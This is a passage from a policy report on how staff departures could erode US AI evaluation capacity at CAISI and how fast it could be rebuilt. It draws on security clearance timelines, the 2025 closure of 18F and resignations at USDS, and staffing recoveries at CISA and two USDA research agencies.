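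CAISI's beginnings give a rough idea of how long rebuilding might take. It reached its first testing agreements about nine months after its launch, under an administration that wanted it to succeed. A new team could probably move faster, because the agreements and test software might still exist. But even a delay of a few months would be harmful if a dangerous model appeared in the president's first spring.

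### When the knowledge moves

When an expert resigns, their know-how sometimes moves to a new employer more or less intact. In May 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and climate agency, announced that it would stop updating its database of American disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in damage. Adam Smith, the scientist who had led the work, left NOAA and joined Climate Central, a non-profit research group. In October Climate Central relaunched the database under Smith's direction and added 14 disasters from the first half of 2025.

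The gap lasted about five months, a much better outcome than Fogbank's. But NOAA had already published the record back to 1980 and explained its methods, and Smith knew how to combine the insurance and government data behind it. A former CAISI evaluator would have to leave behind the centre's unpublished results and its access to unreleased models. The disaster database also depended heavily on one expert, so we can learn little from its revival about whether a scattered team can work together again.

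Whether a team's know-how survives depends partly on where its members go. In February 2025, when mass layoffs at NIST seemed imminent, Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, suggested watching whether the displaced staff clustered at particular companies or started new ventures. The same question applies to CAISI. If five of its cyber specialists moved to METR together, they could keep most of their shared habits, and a later government could try to hire them back as a group.

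CAISI would lose its whole cyber team if the members left together. Staggered departures protect the government's work in the meantime but scatter the people who leave. The choice depends on whether CAISI is likely to survive. Leaving one at a time does less damage while CAISI can still hire and train newcomers, but leaving together would be better if closure were certain.

### How to measure the loss

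Lockheed could count hours per aircraft, but an evaluation team has no equally simple measure. Counting finished evaluations would repeat the mistake Thompson found at Calship, because a weakened team could finish as many as before while missing more problems.

A repeat test would be better. DeepSeek V4 Pro would suit it, because CAISI has tested it before and can keep an unchanged copy. The current team would measure what the model could do on a set of unpublished tasks and record how long the testing took. After several departures, the new team would get the same model, tasks and files, but not the earlier results. If it got less out of the model or took much longer, the team had probably lost some skill. The new team could then try a second set of tasks with a former member available by phone, and any improvement would suggest how much the files had left out.

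Testers could also plant known faults in a set of results, such as a wrongly marked question or a response the software cut short, and count how many each team caught. To measure relationships with companies, CAISI could track how long developers took to answer technical questions or to supply a model with fewer safeguards.

A new team might do well on an old model only because better methods had become public, which would distort some of these comparisons. The British institute could run the same tests at the same times to show how much an intact team had improved over the period. But CAISI would have to take the first measurements before its people left, and a manager who has already lost two of five evaluators may not be able to spare the other three.

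## Security clearances and how long they take to restore

An evaluator who returned in 2029 with up-to-date skills could start on CAISI's unclassified tests at once, but would need a security clearance to work on its classified ones. Restoring a clearance takes from a few days to most of a year, depending mainly on how long the person has been away and where they worked in the meantime.

### From job offer to classified work

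Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. A government agency, or a contractor that already handles secrets, has to offer the candidate a job that needs one and sponsor them. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire covering past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. An investigator checks the answers against official records and, for higher levels, interviews people who know the candidate. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does this vetting for 95% of the federal government, its then director testified in 2024 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Personnel Vetting, Security Clearance Reform, and Trusted Workforce 2.0*, 2026).

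In adjudication, the next step, an official weighs the findings and decides whether the candidate is eligible to see classified information. RAND distinguishes this decision from two others, on whether someone is suitable for federal employment and whether they can hold a position of public trust. A biologist could therefore be found suitable to work at NIST but still be ineligible to attend classified meetings.

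The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) require people who are eligible for access to classified information to have a security briefing before they see any. Access to sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, or to special access programmes, which have extra restrictions, requires a further decision, with a separate briefing and secrecy agreement. An evaluator with a Top Secret clearance still couldn't see intelligence on a foreign hacking unit's tools until the government had admitted them to the compartment that holds it.

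This last step can be slow. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record contractors' complaints about it at a March 2026 meeting. An Air Force pilot program had cut the processing time by 60–80%, but other parts of the military had not yet adopted it.

### Which AI tests need a clearance

CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations, so much of its work needs no clearance. An evaluation has to be secret when its questions, correct answers or results would help an attacker.

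Testing what AI models know about nuclear weapons is the clearest case of safety work that requires a clearance. American law treats nuclear weapon design information as classified from the moment someone produces it. An evaluator can't judge a model's advice on a warhead without knowing the correct answer, and that usually requires a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of Top Secret. For this reason, the National Nuclear Security Administration tested a version of Anthropic's Claude in a Top Secret setting in 2024.

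In cyber testing, anyone can measure whether a model finds a planted flaw in a practice network, but comparing its methods with those of foreign intelligence services, or trying it against a copy of a sensitive government system, requires classified knowledge. The June 2026 executive order made the government's main measurement of cyber abilities classified, which has increased the value of a clearance to anyone who tests hacking skills.

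Biologists can do more of their work without a clearance, because much of the relevant science is in journals. They need one mainly to learn what foreign weapons programmes have tried and where they got stuck. That helps them choose which steps of a procedure to test.

### Current waiting times

Official figures differ partly because some leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The government-wide figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. Those for defence contractors come from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances.

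| Clearance | Whom the figure covers | Average days from start to decision | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret level | Whole executive branch, January–March 2026 | 85 | Fastest 90% |
| Top Secret level | Whole executive branch, January–March 2026 | 148 | Fastest 90% |
| Secret | Defence contractors, reported September 2026 | 197 | All |
| Top Secret | Defence contractors, reported September 2026 | 243 | All |
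| Q | Energy Department contractors, fiscal 2024 | 144–174 | Fastest 90% |

The Q figures are also from ClearanceJobs. They were probably similar in 2025, since Energy Department slides in the ISOO minutes include monthly averages of 153 and 187 days. The department's lower L clearance, equivalent to Secret, took 96 days in early 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025).

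Adjudication has replaced investigation as the slowest stage for contractors. A Top Secret case takes 20 days for initial paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A DCSA adviser explained at the March meeting that investigators had worked through their backlog and so sent adjudicators a large number of cases. Adjudicators had a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret cases at the time.

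Waits are still much shorter than they used to be. Senator Mark Warner recalled at the 2024 hearing that the backlog had once reached 750,000 cases and that a Top Secret clearance took about two years on average. ClearanceJobs (2018) reported that it took 385 days at the Energy Department in early 2018. The government-wide wait for a Top Secret clearance fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 in early 2026, but the target is 75. All these numbers may be inaccurate, because GAO has found the government's data on clearance times insufficiently reliable.

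If CAISI hired an uncleared engineer for a Top Secret post on inauguration day in 2029, a clearance that took 148 days would arrive on 17 June. One that took the contractors' 243 days would arrive on 20 September, eight months into the new president's term.

The engineer could probably start work much sooner. Agencies can make a preliminary determination after checking fingerprints and the most revealing records. This took an average of 24 days for high-risk posts in spring 2026. About 80% of new workers don't have to wait for the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter. A preliminary determination doesn't always include temporary access to classified information, so in many cases the engineer would spend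 the spring on unclassified tests.

### What ends when an official leaves

When employees leave, they lose access to classified information, and the agency must remove them from continuous vetting, the automated record checks that have replaced reinvestigations every few years. The agency must also stop any investigation still under way, so an evaluator who resigned four months into a five-month wait for a clearance would leave without one.

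People can remain eligible for access to classified information after their access ends. The War Department's count of eligible people, for example, includes some who have left but are still in the system. A new sponsor can revive a former official's eligibility without repeating the whole process if the break has been short enough.

For many years, an official returning after a break of more than 24 months needed a full new investigation, according to ClearanceJobs Blog's *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding*. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018, replaces the 24-month limit with two longer ones. Someone away for less than 36 months fills in a new questionnaire and gives fingerprints, and needs a new investigation only if something worrying turns up. Someone away for between 36 months and five years also goes through selected checks.

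The longer limits are not yet generally in force. They depend on DCSA moving to a new system of investigations. According to the blog, that move was expected to be possible in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The FBI became the first agency to offer investigations under the new standards in April 2026, and the Performance Accountability Council expects every investigating agency to offer them by the end of September 2027. Until then, a two-year limit is the safer assumption for anyone planning to leave.

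The table applies both rules to someone whom an agency sponsors again on 20 January 2029.

| Last day in government | Time away | Two-year limit | Trusted Workforce 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 47 months | Full new investigation | Questionnaire and selected checks |
| 31 December 2026 | 24 months and 20 days | Full new investigation | Questionnaire and fingerprints |
| 1 February 2027 | Just under 24 months | No full investigation | Questionnaire and fingerprints |

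An evaluator who resigned at the end of December 2026 would reach the two-year limit less than three weeks before the new president took office. Waiting until just after 20 January 2027 would keep them within the limit only if CAISI sponsored them on the president's first day. If a new director did not call until April 2029, the evaluator would need to have stayed until April 2027. An engineer who joined in March 2024 already has a reason under the reinstatement rules to wait until then.

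The reform may well have made these dates irrelevant by 2029, but it has a history of missing deadlines. The computer system behind it was due in 2019 and was still unfinished by the 2024 hearing, after $850 million of spending. If the next sympathetic president took office only in January 2033, even the new rules would not help someone who left before January 2028, because they would have been away for more than five years.

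Most people who missed the limit would face a delay of several months. At early 2026 speeds, an official who left in February 2025 would wait about five months for a Top Secret clearance, and might have temporary access for part of that time. The delay would be a problem for a president who wants classified tests in the first spring, but a much smaller one than having nobody who knows how to run them.

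Returning staff may also save time on the separate decision about whether they are suitable for federal employment. In September 2025 the Office of Personnel Management let agencies base that decision on an existing favourable security decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*.

### Staying cleared outside government

Someone who leaves government can avoid a break in their clearance by moving straight to another job that needs one. ODNI classes a federal employee's move to a contractor as a "transfer of trust", the same category as a move between agencies. Such transfers within the War Department took up to two days in spring 2026. But the new employer must have classified work for the person to do, and can't sponsor someone just to keep their clearance active until 2029.

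The national laboratories may be the best fit for evaluators who work on nuclear risks. Contractors run Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore for the Energy Department, and many scientists there hold Q clearances. RAND also has cleared researchers, because it runs research centres for the War Department and other agencies. An evaluator at one of these laboratories or at RAND could keep a clearance and perhaps go on testing models, though without CAISI's agreements with developers.

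AI companies are harder to judge from outside. A company needs a facility clearance, sponsored by a government agency or a cleared contractor. Several leading developers have taken on classified work, but their engineers on other projects would not need a clearance and so would probably lose theirs. Secure rooms are another bottleneck, and industry representatives told the March meeting that getting one accredited took 12 to 18 months. The 2025 defence authorisation act created a pilot programme that lets small contractors and universities rent classified computing. This could eventually help an independent evaluator, though it would still need a sponsor and a contract.

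People an agency borrows under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act still need vetting. The Department of Energy's *HQFMSP Chapter 3* (2020) treats them much like contractors for clearance purposes. A CAISI employee on loan to a university would probably have no break in service.

### Clearances revoked for political reasons

All these dates assume that the government lets a former employee's eligibility expire on the normal schedule. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials, nearly all of whom had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of Hunter Biden's emails. In March he withdrew access to classified information from prominent opponents, including Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, and from officials who had served under Biden.

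The April case is closer to a CAISI evaluator's position. Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, the first director of CISA, who had contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The same memorandum suspended clearances at organisations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. Someone who leaves government and keeps a clearance through a private employer could therefore lose it because of a colleague, and a well-known critic of the administration could become a liability to their employer.

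Staying in government does not give complete protection either. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, including Vinh Nguyen, a senior data scientist at the National Security Agency who worked on AI. Losing a clearance usually ends a job like his, even if the employee has formal protection against dismissal.

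Ordinary revocations follow a slower procedure, in which a contractor's employee can contest the government's reasons before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. In the year before March 2026, that office reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate, according to its director. Presidential revocations have bypassed such procedures, and courts have been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, did persuade a federal judge to block the revocation of his clearance, but only in December 2025, nine months after Trump's order.

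The revocations have also confused employers. Contractors said in March 2026 that they had received no formal guidance on the orders, particularly about former intelligence leaders who sat on company boards and had lost their clearances.

No CAISI evaluator is publicly known to have lost a clearance this way. Most of the people named in the orders were prominent, and many had criticised or investigated Trump, so the risk is probably low for a junior engineer and higher for someone who resigns in public protest. A new president could reverse the orders immediately. But under ODNI's standards, a federal official must separately approve reinstating eligibility after a revocation, and the people affected might have to wait for that approval like everyone else.

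### CISA's queue

CISA, for example, began hiring again through this system after heavy staff losses in 2025. On 9 September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that the acting director, Nick Andersen, was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff.

The agency had already found these 250 people, about eight times as many as work at CAISI. At early 2026 speeds, anyone who entered the queue on the day of the report and needed a Top Secret clearance would have waited until about 4 February 2027. Some had presumably been waiting for months already, and others may have needed only a Secret clearance. The longer the wait, the more of them are likely to accept other jobs. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on working for the government because of the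 vetting.

CISA was also competing with other agencies for investigators. The Performance Accountability Council reported that DCSA's pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 that spring, partly because the military and other agencies had sent in more requests. CAISI could face the same competition in early 2029, when it would be recruiting while a new administration was trying to clear its own appointees.

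Federal law lets major-party presidential candidates request clearances for likely members of their transition teams before the election, and requires the government to finish those checks, as far as practicable, by the day after the vote. Waiting until election day to start would leave only 74 days before the 2029 inauguration, half the average time for a Top Secret clearance in early 2026. A few former evaluators on a transition team could be cleared in time to read CAISI's classified results before the new president took office, though they would have to join a candidate's campaign operation.

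## 18F and the US Digital Service after 2025

The Obama administration created 18F and the US Digital Service (USDS) in 2014, after Healthcare.gov, its health insurance website, crashed at its launch. Both teams hired engineers and designers, many of them from private companies, to improve the government's websites and software. In early 2025, a new administration that distrusted their staff abolished 18F overnight and kept USDS under a new name. Neither team tested AI models, but they give CAISI's staff recent examples of a sudden closure and a mass resignation.

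### How the teams differed before 2025

18F was named after the address of the General Services Administration (GSA), 1800 F Street in Washington. It grew out of a White House fellowship for technologists, some of whom wanted to stay in government when their terms ended. *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) compares 18F to the Peace Corps, because it worked only where agencies had invited it, and the US Digital Service (USDS) to the Marines, because it had White House backing and sometimes arrived at failing projects uninvited. Hartley helped found 18F, but the article is frank about 18F's weaknesses.

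18F and USDS were also funded differently. 18F lived on a long-term loan from a GSA fund, which it had to repay by charging agencies for its work, while USDS relied mainly on money from Congress. In its early years 18F cost GSA more than it earned, and auditors found that it had broken federal rules, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that it had misled agencies about the security of Login.gov, a sign-in system. 18F later won back some of the agencies' trust, and it had completed 455 projects by its tenth anniversary.

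| | 18F | US Digital Service |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | GSA | The White House budget office, then a separate White House unit from January 2025 |
| Main work | Projects that agencies asked it to join | Urgent technical problems |
| Money | Fees from agencies, backed by a loan | Mainly appropriations from Congress |
| Staff in early 2025 | 85 to 90 at closure | About 105 to 200, depending on the source |
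| Losses in February and March 2025 | Everyone still in the team | 30 to 50 dismissed and 21 resigned |
| January 2026 | Closed | About 70 staff |

### The closure of 18F

Elon Musk, who led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting programme, announced on X on 1 February 2025 that 18F had been "deleted". He was responding to an article that portrayed the team as left-wing. GSA closed 18F four weeks later, in an email sent at 1:01 a.m. on Saturday 1 March. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) reported that Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran GSA's technology division, told staff that 18F was "non-critical". The staff went on leave immediately, and their jobs were to end 60 days later.

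Shedd cited a GSA instruction to cut "non-essential consulting", which the agency defined as work producing only things like reports, research or coaching. But much of 18F's work was building software. The former staff's *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025) states that the team was also charging other agencies $250 an hour and had tens of millions of dollars' worth of work waiting. If 18F mostly paid for itself, as the appeal claims, closing it saved little.

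In *Interrupted projects*, former 18F staff have since listed the work they had to abandon. They had no time to brief the agencies they were working for. One team was about four months into a two-year project to replace the software that tracks migrant children in government care. The old system often broke down and had lost some children's medical records. Another team had spent three months interviewing people for the agency that regulates alcohol labels, but had not finished its recommendations. The agency could either drop the project or pay a contractor to start again.

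These accounts come from people with good reason to stress the damage. Their most telling example is 18F's work on a common data format for environmental reviews and a tool to speed up construction permits. The former staff say that after 18F closed, a new executive order cited this work and a new team took it over. The team's members had to leave other projects and needed time to learn what 18F already knew. The Trump administration still wanted the work, so a change of priorities cannot explain the delay.

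Some of 18F's output was safer because its parent office had already taken it over and maintained it, including Login.gov, Cloud.gov (a web-hosting service) and a design kit for federal websites. 18F also shared its code and working methods openly by default, so other teams could keep using them. CAISI has less of this protection while it cannot publish its evaluations. Its test software would be more likely to outlast the office if the British institute or another agency were already using it.

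### Where 18F's people went

Shortly before the closure, GSA moved sixteen people from 18F to other jobs in the agency. Many of the rest had found work with state and local governments, civic technology firms, non-profits or startups by March 2026, according to 18F (2026). Nobody has published a full count. The former staff no longer work as a team, though the Federation of American Scientists' project to design successor teams may bring some of them back into contact.

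On 28 May 2025 five former employees appealed on behalf of themselves and about 80 colleagues to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' challenges to dismissal. They argue that GSA had no valid reason for the layoffs and gave them no chance to compete for similar jobs elsewhere in the agency. Within about thirty days of the closure, GSA advertised jobs similar to some of theirs. They also argue that the administration was punishing them for their perceived politics, their support for diversity programmes and their objections to DOGE's demands for access to sensitive systems.

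Musk declared 18F "deleted" nine days before Shedd asked for full access to its systems, so the dispute over access cannot have prompted that first announcement, though it may have hastened the closure. Musk's response to the article fits the claim about politics better. CAISI's staff therefore can't easily judge how much 18F's open resistance contributed to its end, and keeping quiet might not have saved the team.

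The appeal was still pending in March 2026. Newsday reported that Trump had fired the board's chairwoman before the former staff filed it. The board's dockets are not public, according to Federal Worker Rights' *MSPB update* (2026), so the appeal's progress is hard to follow. The former staff want their jobs back with full back pay, but most of them appear to have been on fixed-term appointments, which might have expired before they could return. If so, they would also have no reinstatement rights, and a president who wanted them in 2029 would probably have to recruit most of them again.

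### The resignations at the US Digital Service

Trump renamed USDS the US DOGE Service on his first day back in office and set up a temporary organisation inside it to carry out DOGE's plans. Within days, people wearing White House visitors' badges were interviewing the existing staff about their qualifications and political loyalty. Some refused to give their names. On 14 February an email from an anonymous DOGE account dismissed dozens of employees.

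It is unclear what share of the staff was dismissed. Slodysko and Tau (2025), in *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse*, report about 40 dismissals, with about 65 people left. A later article, reposted by The Jackpot as *After Federal Workforce Cuts, DOGE Chief Says ‘we Need to Hire’*, gives about 50 out of 200. People who had taken deferred resignation, as a DOGE personnel representative had urged, may account for part of the difference.

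On 25 February, 21 of the remaining legacy USDS staff resigned together. In a joint letter, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025), they refused to "carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions". They feared that DOGE would use their skills to damage government systems, put Americans' data at risk and dismantle public services. CAISI's staff may share the worry about lending legitimacy. But the 21 also expected their own work to cause harm, and nothing reported so far suggests that this is true of the work of CAISI's evaluators.

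USDS lost different skills through the resignations than through the dismissals. Only one of the 40 or so people dismissed was an engineer, according to Slodysko and Tau. The rest were mostly designers, product managers, and human resources and contracting staff, because Musk had tried to keep the technical experts. Engineers and data scientists then left by choice, including Anne Marshall, the director of data science and engineering, who had spent 13 years at Amazon.

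This probably hindered DOGE for a while, but it also weakened the projects the 21 cared about and won them no concessions. A White House spokesman told Nextgov/FCW that career staff who did not agree with the president or DOGE were not welcome.

People who resigned could at least choose when to leave. *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency* (Goldman, 2025) describes an employee whose whole team had been dismissed and who planned to finish their project alone before resigning. Itir Cole worked on software for tracking diseases such as anthrax. On the day she resigned, nearly all of her team were fired and locked out of their computers, with no time to hand over their work.

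### What survived at the renamed service

By the summer of 2025, USDS was trying to fill 40 posts in its permanent team, according to Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* reported that it had about 70 employees in January 2026. Slodysko and Tau's figures suggest that about 44 people were left after the resignations, which would mean the team had grown by about 26 in eleven months. NOTUS found that in mid-2026 USDS was still replacing people who had been laid off or had quit in protest.

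Few of those 70 were veterans of the old service. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) identified 127 people who held the title of digital services expert or consultant on or after 20 January 2025. Only 20 of them still worked there on 16 January 2026. Staff usually serve for two years, so perhaps half would have left within a year anyway, but about 84% did. GAO's records are incomplete, partly because the White House did not supply much of what GAO requested. If the counts of 70 and 20 are both right, more than two-thirds of the 70 were either newcomers or people who had held other titles.

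USDS's older projects fared better than its team. According to Nextgov/FCW, USDS has largely continued its earlier work, including online passport renewals and veterans' benefits. A former engineer, however, called it "a different organization" and thought it "laughable" for the new leaders to build a reputation on work begun under earlier administrations. The administration did cancel one important project, Direct File, in autumn 2025. USDS had built the free tax-filing service with 18F and others, and it had about 300,000 users that year.

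It is harder to tell whether the old working methods survived. USDS still hires people for two-year terms and sends them to work with agencies. The dismissals hit designers and product managers hardest, which probably weakened its research into what the public needed from a website. But in internal emails that summer, USDS asked staff to recommend designers and product specialists as well as engineers, so it evidently wanted some of those skills back.

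DOGE's temporary organisation within USDS ended on 4 July 2026, the date set in Trump's original order, while USDS itself continued. When the 21 resigned, they could have known that the temporary organisation was due to close in a little over sixteen months, but not whether its work would end with it. GAO thinks some of that work may continue. Even so, a CAISI official who objects to a particular programme should check when it expires before resigning over it.

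### Recruiting technologists again

The administration soon wanted more technologists. In the summer of 2025 it created the National Design Studio in the White House to improve government websites and physical spaces, work that overlaps with what 18F did. Joe Gebbia, an Airbnb co-founder who had worked for DOGE, heads the studio. In December 2025 the administration announced the Tech Force, which aims to recruit 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers. Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief, told Fortune (2026) the following March that the government still lacked some of the skills it needed to modernise its technology.

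More than 25,000 people had expressed interest in the Tech Force by 23 December, but getting recruits into jobs took much longer. About 200 people had been hired by May 2026, but only ten had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. A GSA official blamed veterans' preference in federal hiring, and GSA temporarily put him on leave after he said so publicly.

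If hiring continues at its June to November 2026 pace, the Tech Force will reach 1,000 people in about May 2027, more than a year after its original deadline. Nearly all of the first 500 started in those months, so their two-year terms will end in the second half of 2028, just before the next president's inauguration. To keep them under the next president, agencies would need to find them permanent jobs, which the House bill on technology fellows would make easier.

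The 500 are more than three times as many as the people who were dismissed from the two older teams or resigned together, but they are much less experienced. Everyone at 18F was in the top two grades of the ordinary federal pay scale, and all 21 who resigned from USDS had held senior roles at technology companies.

Kupor has a reasonable case for hiring young people. Fewer than 9% of federal employees are under 30, compared with 22.7% of all workers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How Trump’s OPM director wants to attract tech talent* (2025). The US Digital Corps, an older two-year fellowship for early-career technologists, survived the cuts. It graduated its largest class yet in July 2026 (Robles, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, 2026). But new recruits need experienced colleagues to learn from. When the 21 resigned, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of USDS, warned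 that the government would struggle to hold contractors to account without USDS's expertise. Recent graduates who write good code are still less likely than experienced staff to notice when a contractor's estimate is absurd.

One former 18F employee predicted that the government would never attract such people again. The response to the Tech Force suggests that young technologists will still apply, but it is not evidence that senior people will return. USDS now requires staff to work in Washington and does not pay for relocation, while 18F had employees in more than a dozen other states. Some former 18F staff would therefore have to move to take a similar job.

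### What CAISI's staff can learn from the two teams

Staff decisions to stay or leave don't explain why USDS survived and 18F did not. 18F's staff did not choose to leave, and USDS survived because Trump decided, before anyone had resigned, to use it as a base for DOGE. The teams also already differed in their funding, their distance from the White House and the kind of staff they hired.

The 21 people who resigned from USDS were about a third of its remaining staff, and the office went on without them. Those who stayed kept projects going long enough for newcomers to join, although most of the old experts had gone within a year. A president who wanted to restore the original service in 2029 would inherit an office with projects under way and experience of recruiting technologists, but restoring 18F would require creating a new office before hiring anyone.

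CAISI might cope less well with a similar walkout, because it would lose about ten people, the equivalent of two teams. Encouragingly, the administration wants some of what CAISI does, as with USDS. If that changed, CAISI's staff might get no more warning than 18F's did, so each team should keep its handover notes current even if nobody plans to leave.

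## How fast governments have rebuilt technical staff after deep cuts

Some government technical offices have recovered after losing much of their staff or their role, and their histories give some idea of how long a president would need to rebuild CAISI in 2029. The quickest recovery took about six months from a change of government, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, has never reopened. There is no evidence yet from 18F or USDS, because no sympathetic government has had a chance to restore either.

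An office can fill its vacancies long before the new staff know the work, so the table separates headcount from output and experience.

| Case | Share of staff lost | Headcount recovered | Output or experience recovered | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | About 35% | Not by autumn 2026, more than a year after the main losses | Unknown | Its legal powers and about 2,200 staff |
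| Two US Agriculture Department research agencies | Over half | Nearly 90% in two years, all of it within 33 months | Most output in two years, but far less experience | Their legal duties and about 300 staff |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | All | Never | Partly, in another office | Its founding law and its reports |
| Canada's long-form census | None directly | Not applicable | Six months | The statistics agency that ran it |
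| Australia's Climate Commission | All | Never, as a government body | Within days, outside government | Its members |
| Australia's Climate Change Authority | About 69% | Forecast for about a year after the change of government | First new advice in about six months | Its founding law and about ten staff |

### CISA since 2025

CISA had about 3,400 staff at the end of the Biden administration. By June 2025 roughly 1,000 people had left through buyouts, early retirements and layoffs, and one employee put the remaining workforce at around 2,200, according to *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025). A year later Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, gave Congress the same estimate of the workforce, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels* (2026). On these numbers, CISA lost about 35% of its staff in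 a few months and was no larger a year later. The figures exclude private contractors, many of whom stopped working for CISA when the government cancelled their contracts.

CISA's rebuilding began under the same president who had cut it, though the administration changed its mind well before staff numbers changed. In March 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, was looking to hire 300 people, and in June Mullin set a target of 2,800 staff. Russell Vought, the White House budget director and a past critic of CISA, told Congress that he was willing to work with Mullin on it. According to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026), he now thought the agency could be valuable under new management.

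His fiscal 2027 budget, however, proposed eliminating nearly 900 more posts and cutting over $700 million (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Anyone considering a job at CISA that summer had to weigh what Mullin had said against these proposed cuts. Former employees and other observers told CyberScoop that the administration's treatment of CISA's staff could also put people off.

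Many of the roughly 250 recruits still waiting for clearances in September were meant for what Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, called core teams. If all 250 started and nobody else left, CISA would grow from about 2,200 people to about 2,450. That would close a little over 40% of the gap to Mullin's target of 2,800, which is itself 600 below the old total. Mullin has also described CISA as "about half-staffed from what we need to be", according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. That description is inconsistent with his target, since 2,200 is nearly 80% of 2,800.

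Morale seems to have improved faster than staffing. In *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026), a former chief information officer at the Department of Homeland Security said that CISA had been in a "pretty stark" state a year earlier and was getting much better under Andersen. But Andersen was close to the legal time limit for an acting director, and the White House had no nominee to replace him. Mark Montgomery, a think-tank cyber specialist, blamed the lack of a nominee on Trump's old animosity towards CISA, and said that a confirmed director would help the agency compete for its priorities within the government.

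It is harder to judge whether CISA has replaced the knowledge it lost. Those who left include David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to investigate the effects of the cuts, partly because so little was known about how CISA had replaced that knowledge. In October, CISA published a strategy that includes a yearlong review of its own capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The agency may therefore still be working out what it can do more than two years after the cuts.

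### Two research agencies moved to Kansas City

The Agriculture Department's 2019 relocation offers much better data, because GAO followed it for years. The department decided to move most jobs at two agencies from Washington to Kansas City: the Economic Research Service (ERS), which employs mostly economists, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), which awards about $2 billion a year in grants. Staff had about four months to choose between moving and leaving. About 75% of those affected left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020).

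By July 2020 each agency had about 150 permanent full-time staff, down from over 300 in 2016. According to KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence*, the agriculture secretary had predicted that both would be fully staffed by early 2020. Neither passed its 2018 level until June 2022 or shortly before. The next table, from GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022), compares the last staff count before the relocation with the count two years after it.

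| Permanent full-time staff | ERS, September 2018 | ERS, September 2021 | NIFA, September 2018 | NIFA, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 273 | 246 | 288 | 246 |
| With more than two years at the agency | 229 | 83 | 236 | 51 |
| Share with more than two years | 84% | 34% | 82% | 21% |

Together the agencies had recovered to 88% of their former headcount, but had only 29% as many people with more than two years' service as before. The second figure probably overstates the loss of skill, because GAO counted only years at the agency itself. An economist hired after twenty years of university research would count as new.

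Output recovered before staff experience did. The Economic Research Service published fewer research reports in fiscal 2019 and 2020, then returned to about its usual number in 2021. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture's median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235, but the next year it was shorter than in any of the previous five years. Most of the people doing this work were new, which is encouraging for a president who expects to rely heavily on recruits.

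However, GAO counted reports and days, and quality can decline without showing up in a count, as happened with the Liberty ships. ERS's research reports can also take up to two years, so people who had left may have begun some of those published in 2021.

ERS never cut back its short-term forecasts for farm commodities, because the law requires them. Its managers assigned the remaining staff to them first, and longer research suffered. NIFA could not protect its grant payments in the same way, because its budget team lost seven of its eight members in fiscal 2019. By the end of March 2020, it had made no payments on that year's main grants to universities, although in earlier years between a third and all of these grants had received money by then. Nearly all were funded by the end of May, after NIFA had hired replacements and borrowed five people from a sister agency.

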